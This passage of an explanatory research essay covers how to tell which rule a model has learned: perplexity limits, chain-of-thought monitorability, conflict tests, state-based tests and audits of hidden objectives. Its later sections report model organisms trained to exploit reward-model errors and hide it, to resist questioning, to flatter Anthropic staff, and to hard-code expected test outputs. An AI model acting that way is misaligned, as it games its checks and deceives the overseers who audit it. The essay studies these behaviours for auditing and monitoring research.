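where c is the gain per year at a fixed loss. He found a gain of 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at fixed loss was 52 percent of the total, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. If these figures carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would. With pre-training capped, companies would put more effort into everything else, and the past rate of improvement at fixed loss may be a poor guide to what they could then achieve.

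Reasoning models may also explain why OpenAI's perplexity figures depart sharply from their earlier trend in 2026 while two indices of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long written answer well can score well even if its base model is ordinary, and a better base model may not use the extra length equally well. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

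### How a limit could change the measurement

The correlation between loss and capability was observed when developers wanted the lowest loss they could get. Under a limit based on loss, a developer might prefer a higher loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way. Any inspector would notice this trick, but subtler ones may exist. The second drawback in oaoage's summary of Kaplan's article is that developers can change the measured loss by changing the training data mix or the evaluation format.

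The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica reads Anthropic's article the same way and adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. These objections are about incentives and would apply even if loss measured the capability of today's base models perfectly.

Loss has an advantage over the most obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. One METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity much better for this purpose than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training. A limit on computing power would miss these gains, which would show up as a lower loss. According to oaoage, Anthropic's answer is to combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much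 AI speeds up AI research. The company also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

### Loss and unwritten reasoning

Base-model loss seems to predict one safety-relevant ability rather well. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This works best on tasks that the model cannot do without writing down the steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how different stages of development affect how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

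Lower base-model perplexity improved models' ability to reason without writing out the steps, as did some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. They take the combined results to indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

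draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and finds a strong correlation. The post calls on all leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has done, how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks that the models can complete without writing out their reasoning.

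One possible reason for the link is that pre-training rewards unwritten reasoning wherever it helps to predict the text. A model that predicts held-out text cannot make notes between one token and the next. Suppose a comment in a program gives the product of 17 and 23, two numbers from the line above. The programmer may have used a calculator, but the model has to arrive at 391 without writing out any steps. If it can only guess the first digit from ten equally likely ones, its loss on that digit is 2.3 nats, but if it has worked out the product internally, the loss is almost zero.

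The correlation probably has other causes too, since larger models tend to have both a lower loss and more capacity for internal computation. Because architecture also has an effect, two models with equal loss could differ in how much they can work out without writing. Even so, a developer who sees the base-model loss fall sharply has good reason to retest whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought still catches what it should. The developer cannot tell from the loss how a model uses its ability to reason without writing. A model that silently checks its arithmetic and one that also silently plans to deceive a user in some rare situation could have almost the same loss.

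### Tracking capability and certifying behaviour

People who disagree about loss often have different uses in mind. Some use it to track capability, which means estimating how well models will do on average over many ordinary tasks. Others want to use it to certify a behaviour, which means showing that a given model will do a particular thing, or will never do it, in specified situations. The hidden-rule argument is mainly an objection to using loss for certification.

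By OpenAI's figures, log-perplexity fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the recent model. In the earlier example, nearly always going wrong in one context in a million raised a model's average loss by only 0.0000046 nats, about one part in 33,000 of that fall. Even at the slower rate of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved enough to offset that increase in less than two hours. A model could therefore get much worse in such rare contexts while its average loss reached a record low.

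There is a stronger case for using loss to track capability. This use concerns averages over fairly common kinds of text, where a low loss does limit a model's errors, and it relies on a correlation observed across many models. It doesn't require assuming that two models with the same loss follow the same rules. But the correlation may partly depend on similar training, which tends to make models resolve the same ambiguities in similar ways. Developers who adopt a new architecture or use more reinforcement learning therefore have reason to measure the relation between loss and capability again.

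O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that we cannot tell from perplexity what an agent will do "when handed an API key", that is, once it has access to other software. This is correct, and it would be decisive if perplexity were supposed to certify a model as safe. But O'Shei goes too far in treating this as a reason to doubt that perplexity can set a boundary at all. Pachocki's proposal uses loss as a signal that models are about to become more capable, and requires separate progress in understanding and monitoring them before developers go further. Loss could be a fairly good signal for this purpose as long as developers report it honestly and also track what post-training adds.

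A developer could still misread such a limit by assuming that everything on the permitted side of it is safe. GPT-4o's base model has a log-perplexity of about 0.904, well above the 0.68 to 0.70 window, yet fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o recommend violence. A limit on loss would roughly restrict how capable a model with bad behaviour could be, but it would not make the behaviour less likely. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how rough the restriction would be. The milestone that would let developers cross a limit concerns particular behaviours, so they would need to test for those behaviours directly.

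## How can a test be designed to show which rule a model learned?

A conflict test, whose inputs separate rival rules, can provide evidence that held-out loss cannot. Designing one takes seven steps:

1. List the rules that fit the training data.
2. Find inputs on which those rules disagree.
3. Confirm that the model does well on ordinary inputs.
4. Work out the chance level, meaning the score a model could reach without following any of the rules.
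5. Compare the probabilities of the rival answers as well as counting correct ones.
6. Rule out failures that only concern the format of the answer.
7. Repeat the test with other seeds and at other checkpoints.

The language a^n b^n is a good worked example because Mészáros and colleagues published scores for several architectures, and readers can calculate by hand the score each rival rule would produce.

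### Where the rival rules disagree

The balancing procedure adds whichever letter is short, and the opening-run procedure matches only the a's before the first b. A third procedure, the top-up procedure, fits the training strings just as well. It adds b's until the whole string has at least as many b's as a's, then stops. A network could plausibly learn this because no training string has an a after a b, so it would never need to add a's.

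| Prompt | Balancing adds | Top-up adds | Opening-run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaab (ordinary) | bb | bb | bb |
| abaa | bb | bb | nothing |
| bbaab | a | nothing | nothing |

A tester who used only prompts like abaa could not tell balancing from top-up, and one who used only prompts like bbaab could not tell top-up from opening-run.

A computer can try every short prompt. Of the 251 off-distribution prompts with eight letters, 69 already have equal numbers of a's and b's. All three procedures stop there, so these prompts do not distinguish them. Another 89 prompts have too many a's, and 93 have too many b's. The table shows how often each procedure would end with equal counts.

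| Procedure | 69 equal prompts | 89 with too many a's | 93 with too many b's | All 251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-up | 100% | 100% | 0% | 62.9% |
| Opening-run | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |

The Transformers that Mészáros and colleagues trained averaged 65.7 percent on these prompts, and the best of the 20 ordinary runs by Reizinger and colleagues reached 63 percent. Both figures are close to the top-up procedure's score, so a Transformer that seems to have partly learned the equal-counts rule might instead be following a different rule almost perfectly. Or it might balance about half of the unequal prompts of each kind, which would give a similar total. Separate scores for the three groups of prompts would show which it does, but the published averages combine them.

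### Ordinary inputs and the chance level

If a model fails on ordinary inputs, its failures on conflict inputs are weak evidence of which rule it learned. For example, the linear model in the same experiments ended every string immediately. This is right for only one of the five ordinary eight-letter prompts, so the model scored 20 percent on them. The LSTM, the Transformer and the other two architectures scored 100 percent.

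The linear model scored 27.5 percent on off-distribution prompts by stopping immediately, well above the reported chance level of 15.4 percent for random tokens. Models rarely pick tokens at random, but they often have simple habits, such as always stopping or always giving the most common answer. A better chance level is the highest score that any such habit would get. The tester can also remove the inputs that a habit gets right. For example, a model that always stops would score zero without the 69 equal prompts.

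### Probabilities and formats

Suppose that after abaa, one model gives b a probability of 0.48 and the end marker 0.50, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.98. Under greedy decoding, both stop at once and both count as failures, although the first nearly continued. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities shows the difference:

ln(0.48/0.50) = −0.04, but ln(0.01/0.98) = −4.6

The tester should compare the probabilities the model gives to each rule's next token at the first point where the rules disagree. Comparing the probabilities of whole completions would favour the shorter one, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. The tester should also check that the two probabilities add up to a substantial share of the total. If both are tiny, the model would usually write something else, and their ratio is a poor guide to what a user would see.

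Written answers can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the rule the model learned. Mészáros and colleagues scored only completions that reached an end marker, so a model that rarely finishes its strings is hard to compare with one that always does. Tests of chat models have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1 percent used structured answer formats such as JSON, which can themselves be difficult for a model to produce. In 81.3 percent, at least part of the scoring relied on exact matching, which can reject "eight" when the expected answer is "8". The paper recommends testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model retry.

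A model may give unusable answers in a conflict test because of the format of the questions. To check for this, the tester can ask questions in the same format for which the rival rules give the same answer. If the model gives unusable answers to these as often as to the conflict questions, the format is probably the cause. The tester should also separately count answers that fit neither rule. If a model gives the intended answer 40 percent of the time, the rival answer 35 percent and something else 25 percent, it would be a mistake to report that it follows the rival rule 60 percent of the time.

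### Why more prompts do not replace more seeds

On a^n b^n, the Transformer's score averaged 0.657 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.162. The LSTM's averaged 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.209. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.162²/5 + 0.209²/5) = 0.118

The difference of 0.281 is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is from less than 1 to about 56 percentage points. The Transformer probably extrapolates this rule better, but how much better is unclear. Mészáros and colleagues also compared several architectures on six languages, and with that many comparisons, one or two differences of this size could well arise by chance.

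All 251 answers from one run come from the same trained network, so they are one observation of what training produces. Five runs on 251 prompts produce 1,255 answers for each architecture. Treating those answers as independent observations would make the standard error seem to be only 0.019 and the difference almost 15 standard errors.

More prompts would hardly help, because nearly all of the variance in scores comes from differences between runs. If the 251 prompts were a random sample from a much larger set, that sampling would add only about 0.0009 to the variance of each run's score, which totals 0.026 for the Transformer and 0.044 for the LSTM. Unlimited prompts would only raise the difference from 2.38 to 2.41 standard errors. Twenty seeds instead of five would raise it to about 4.8, if the averages and standard deviations stayed the same.

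The number of seeds researchers need depends on how small a difference they want to detect. With this much variation, about eight seeds per architecture give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 28 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 55 seeds per architecture.

Even when several runs agree, a lot of uncertainty remains. If 45 percent of all runs learned another rule, a sample of five runs would still miss it about one time in twenty. A sample of 20 runs would miss a rule learned by 14 percent of runs just as often. Publishing the score of every run also helps, because an average of 50 percent could come from runs that each follow a rule half of the time or from two groups of runs that follow opposite rules. McCoy and colleagues could see how widely their BERT models differed on swapped subjects and objects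 only because they had trained 100 of them.

Training with several seeds matters for claims about an architecture or a training method. Someone who only wants to know how one finished model behaves doesn't need other seeds, but does benefit from more prompts. At a score of 50 percent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 251 prompts and 1 point with 2,500. Such calculations are still uncommon. Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

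The tester should also use more than one checkpoint and choose them in advance. OLMo3's score on the running-answer test swung between checkpoints, so a single one can mislead. Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards inflates the score. If a run's score varied independently between ten checkpoints with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 15 points above the mean.

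### Tests built on states

Listing rival rules is hard for a task as complicated as a board game or a city map. Researchers can instead test whether the model keeps track of the right state. A state is everything about the text so far that affects which continuations the rules allow. In a^n b^n, the prefixes aab and aaabb lead to the same state, because both must be followed by one more b and then the end marker. A model that has learned the language should allow the same continuations after both.

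The prefixes aaaaa and aaaaaa lead to different states, but the next token doesn't distinguish them because either a or b can follow each. The shortest continuation that separates them is five b's followed by the end marker, which is valid after the first prefix but not the second. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states have a continuation that separates them, but it may be long.

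Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. To illustrate the weakness of checking only the next token, they use a version of Connect Four that has seven columns of 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it does not track the board.

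The test uses two kinds of score, compression and distinction. Compression measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. Distinction uses prefixes that lead to different states, and measures whether the model accepts a continuation only after the prefix that allows it. Distinction recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. In the main experiments, a model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every token in it a probability above 0.01.

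The best-known application used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers built a map with 4,580 intersections and converted each trip into an origin and a destination followed by turn-by-turn directions. They trained Transformers to predict the next direction. One set of models learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city. For each set, they analysed the model that did best on held-out data.

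By the usual measures, these models had learned the map. Almost all of their preferred turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places. The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours |
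|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The routes in the shortest-route data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, so a single detour was probably enough to make the model produce an invalid route in most cases.

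Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one.

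Low distinction recall shows that a model trained on shortest routes did not learn the whole map, but not that it predicted its own data badly. A perfect model of that data would give no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, yet the test counts every legal turn on the map as allowed. The low compression score is harder to explain like this, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the taxi reached the intersection. The detour test is also harder for the models trained on shortest routes, because detours are outside their training distribution, whereas random walks contain many similar turns.

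The same method revealed a difference between two models of the board game Othello that had looked alike on earlier tests. The model trained on random synthetic games scored well on compression and distinction and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the model trained on championship games scored badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. In both domains, the more varied data produced the model that tracked the state better. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every fully specified seating puzzle for three people but had a compression score of only 0.21 on partial descriptions, though later models may do better.

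State-based tests work only if the tester knows the true states and can describe them with a finite set of rules. This is possible for games, maps and simple puzzles but not for most natural text. The results also depend on the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, a model that gives a token a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after another counts as treating the two prefixes differently.

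### Testing what a model learns next

The way a model learns a new task can also show how it represents a problem. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models on small artificial datasets and observed how the models extended them to new inputs. For a game, they randomly assigned each board position a label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on a few labelled examples. A model that represents the game by board positions should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The researchers repeated this with many random labellings, because a single one could happen to fit a wrong grouping of sequences.

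Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted held-out orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and one was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

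This comparison somewhat favours the second model. The force depends on the planet's mass, but an orbit reveals little about that mass, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The orbits do show the distance, though, and three of the five formulas did not contain it.

In simpler domains, Vafa and colleagues found signs of the rule that the models had learned instead. One artificial language describes steps left and right along a line of five positions. Left steps are illegal at the left end and right steps at the right end, while the three middle positions allow the same moves. The models tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned one Othello model to draw the board, and it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. Grouping boards by their legal moves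 may be enough to predict one legal move, but not to answer a question about how many black pieces are on the board. Models whose behavior in this test depended more on the true board also did better on such questions after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning makes this approach more revealing than looking at the original outputs, but also harder to interpret. A poor result could mean that the model lacks the right representation or that brief fine-tuning failed to use it.

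### Checking whether a test is off-distribution

The designer of an artificial language knows which prompts have zero probability. Someone who tests a large commercial model usually doesn't know what it trained on, and a question that looks new may be common in its data. Testers usually guard against this by searching for copied test items, but a test can closely resemble the training data without any copying.

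Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured such closeness by comparing how often words occur in a benchmark and in a training corpus:

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. The cross-entropy is low if the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models scored higher when their training corpus had a lower cross-entropy.

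Researchers tested whether the words themselves mattered by selecting documents, from one corpus at a time, whose vocabulary was closer to that of seven target benchmarks. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy in one corpus and about 8 in another. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. Copying is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because in samples from the corpora, fewer than 0.3 percent of the items in nine of twelve benchmarks shared a 13-word sequence with any document, although the share reached 11 percent for one benchmark in one corpus.

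A difference between two models on a conflict test could therefore come partly from the vocabulary of their training data. The tester can reduce this problem by using the same words in ordinary and conflict items and changing only their order. But word frequencies can't show whether a conflict item is off-distribution. The strings aabb and abab have the same unigram cross-entropy because they contain the same letters in the same proportions, but only aabb belongs to a^n b^n. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores syntax, and it did not predict which corpora would lead to better results on tests of grammar or arithmetic.

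### Invented languages

Another approach is to invent a task so strange that the training data are very unlikely to contain it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, testing Qwen3 both with and without its thinking mode. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that only recombines familiar patterns of text. The prompts explained the rules of the languages but gave no examples of correct output, and following the rules meant writing text that would be very improbable in ordinary English.

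One test checks whether a model does more than repeat symbols it has seen in its prompt. Two prompts contained the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One asked for an ordinary English story, and the other asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. A model that only repeats what is in its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical story, the pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57 percent after the second. For OLMo 2, the figures were 0.6 and 71 percent. The researchers had removed the text surrounding the stories before calculating these figures, but the difference also appeared in the raw outputs of every model except Llama 3, where it was too small to be reliable.

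The hardest task was to translate into a language of digits and punctuation marks, with about 17 rules and no characters in common between the prompt and the correct answer. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to the correct one, and the median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with its thinking mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The low scores are hard to interpret, because a model may fail either by following familiar patterns or because 17 rules are too many to combine. The story test avoids this problem because the rival explanation predicts a specific result.

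The researchers also checked whether the tasks might have appeared in the models' training data. They searched eight large text collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, a paraphrase of a single rule, in unrelated contexts. They then used a program that predicts the next token by finding the longest matching passage in a collection. It predicted a token from the correct answer for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts. Thirteen tokenisers split the sample answers for many of the languages into unusually short pieces, a sign that such text is rare in the tokenisers' training data.

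These searches make memorisation unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the models had not seen similar tasks. A search for exact strings would miss the same kind of puzzle written with other symbols. The companies behind GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 also have not published all their training data, so the eight collections are only a stand-in for the data those models were trained on.

### Do impossible prompts matter in use?

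A difference between two rules does no harm if it appears only on inputs that never arise. However, prompts with zero or tiny probability under the training data can be common in use, even if nobody ever asks a working system to complete abaa. For example, a street may close, a customer may mix two languages, or a company may connect the model to software that did not exist when it was trained.

A model can also put itself off-distribution, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the source would never produce, about 63 percent of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one such token. After that token, the model is continuing a text that its training data did not cover. The taxi models had the same problem after a detour.

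The objection is a good reason to choose conflict inputs that resemble expected use. For a route planner, closed streets are more relevant than random strings of turns. Bean and colleagues give a related example from mathematics. Questions on a no-calculator exam use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Prompts like abaa are still useful for research into what a training method tends to produce.

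### What happens when a test becomes public?

Once a test is online, later models may train on it. This matters more for a conflict test than for most others, because its items supply the information that the original data lacked. When Reizinger and colleagues added strings that showed how to restore equal counts, their models' average score nearly doubled. A high score after such training shows that the model has learned the intended rule for inputs of this kind, but not what it would have learned from the original data.

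Even pilot testing can leak a task. Zimmerman and colleagues report that ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of one of their rules weeks after they first tried out the rule. They can't say how this happened, but note that new rules of the same kind would be easy to create.

Testers can therefore publish their method of generating items and keep the items private. For a^n b^n, there are 1,048,565 off-distribution prompts with 20 letters, so a tester can draw a few hundred new ones each time. Testers can also generate new items for tests that use arbitrary symbols or invented place names. Reusing old material is riskier, but more than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so.

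Comparing a model's scores on published and new items also estimates how much it has memorised. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of 500 published items right but only 75 percent of 500 new items from the same generator. The 15-point difference is more than six standard errors, so the model has very probably learned something specific to the published items. If the two scores are equal, the model may still have learned to recognise this kind of test. The tester then needs to present the same conflict between rules in a different form, such as a story problem instead of a list of sums.

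## Can the rule be found when the tester does not know what to look for?

A conflict test works only for rules the tester has thought of. Even a complete list of the rules that fit the training data can leave out the one a model follows on unfamiliar input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came across an example in networks they had trained to classify strings of brackets. Twelve of the networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. This rule is right only about 75 percent of the time on the training distribution, yet the networks scored at least 99 percent there, so they must have used some other procedure on familiar strings. The researchers suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training. It survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which shrinks parameters the task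 does not need.

A tester who has no particular rule in mind can still look inside the model, investigate it in a more open-ended way, compare it with an earlier version, or ask it the same question in many different wordings.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

The bracket task had two rival rules. The equal-count rule accepts a string with as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. In the string `())(`, the surplus of opening brackets runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The equal-count rule accepts the string because the surplus ends at zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the surplus drops below zero at the third bracket. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

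Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers with different depths, settings and seeds, then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but wrong nesting. Sixty-six of the networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 percent of the strings, and three of those 28 rejected all of them.

The researchers predicted these results from the networks' attention on ordinary strings alone. Each network gives its output at the end of the string, so they measured each head's attention from there to each bracket. Some brackets were violations, meaning that the surplus was negative there. In some heads, the amount of attention consistently distinguished violations from other brackets. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. No one-layer network had such a head or learned the rule.

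The prediction was good but not perfect. The researchers compared deeper networks with the same depth and weight decay, using only settings that led to varied behaviour. The median network without such a head scored no higher on nesting than the bottom quarter of networks with one. Attention therefore provided information that the training settings did not, but a tester could still be wrong about a single network.

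The heads could be informative without implementing the rule. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens and tested the networks again. Networks with heads that always favoured violations now followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect. But networks with the more common type of head, which favours violations only if the string ends with a negative surplus, followed the rule more. All the test strings end with a surplus of zero, so these heads attend to everything except the violations, which are the reason to reject the string. That may be why they had made the networks follow the rule less.

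A head can separate violations from other brackets only if the network has tracked the running surplus. Unlike the equal-count rule, the nesting rule requires this information, so the pattern is a sign that the network has learned the nesting rule, even when the head is unhelpful. The researchers suggest that such heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

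Equalising attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Testing a component only on familiar data may therefore greatly understate its importance on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 models trained to turn statements into questions. Models with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb usually moved that verb to the front, but disabling the head changed almost nothing.

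All this required knowing the rival rules and having many networks whose behaviour the researchers had already measured, and someone with a single commercial model has neither. The researchers found the first-bracket rule, which nobody had planned, by grouping the networks according to their answers to off-distribution strings, not by examining attention on ordinary strings. General-purpose measures of internal complexity don't solve the problem either, since they hardly beat random numbers at picking out good OLMo3 checkpoints. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

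### A blind audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams up to about three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The teams knew nothing about the defect.

The organisers had started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge during reinforcement learning. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The organisers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it did so.

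The 47 behaviours fit both "do these 47 things" and "do whatever reward models rate highly". The other five errors served as a conflict test. The model exploited them much more often after this training, although no example had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt. Without the invented documents, it did both much less. The broader rule therefore depended on facts from one stage of training and behaviour from another, so searching only the second stage's data would not have revealed it.

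| Team | Access | How it investigated | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find the objective | over 14 | over 70 |

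The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text they received, or one in 10,000.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts on which it is most active. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features were active, and through them found documents about reward models. Team 2 catalogued the model's odd habits, such as adding film recommendations to unrelated answers, and then traced them to related features.

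Team 3 began the model's answer with a fake private note that it should remember not to mention something, then let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before the team searched for those words, it found a document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that appeared in both the invented documents and the later training data. Marks and colleagues regard this overlap as an accident of the set-up, but believe the team would have succeeded without it.

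Team 1 could have used a much simpler method than sparse autoencoders. When the organisers later searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the audited model, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Sparse autoencoders did better than this method when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, because the invented documents have little in common with a recipe.

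Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. It could not rule out that developers had simply trained the model to do each odd thing. The training data would often have settled the question. Besides having different access, Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to compare methods reliably.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters are public. Their model, too, learned to exploit the held-out errors. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers generalised to these errors, while models trained only to imitate good answers did not.

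The replication was harder to audit by conversation. Marks and colleagues had also tried two ways to get information the model had been trained not to reveal. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed relevant information in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it complete a text about an assistant with strange habits did so in 11.4 percent. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero once the researchers had trained the model to resist questioning.

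A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original Llama model still provided a clue. One feature was active on the invented documents and also when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or exploited several other errors. But in the original model it responded to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning was not obvious. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not already know the answer.

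### From clues to the right hypothesis

A larger set of test cases lets researchers measure how often an audit succeeds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the model's hidden behaviour.

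The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with only ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model completed as plain text, without the chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing were much harder to audit. The agent averaged 22.2 percent success on them, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

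The right tool can uncover a trigger that nobody suspected. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation. When it used a tool that had the model write the user's messages, the simulated users often said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up. It then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models.

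In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. One model passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A tester who already suspected this form of cheating could have checked for it with one well-chosen task.

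### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has kept the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's internal activity in a middle layer from the other's and averaged the result over the texts. The average difference was often related to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

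The researchers interpreted the difference in two ways. First, they translated it into tokens. These included "stocks", "investments" and "high" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model that had come to prefer cats after training only on lists of numbers. Second, they amplified the difference while the fine-tuned model was writing, which made its answers resemble the training data.

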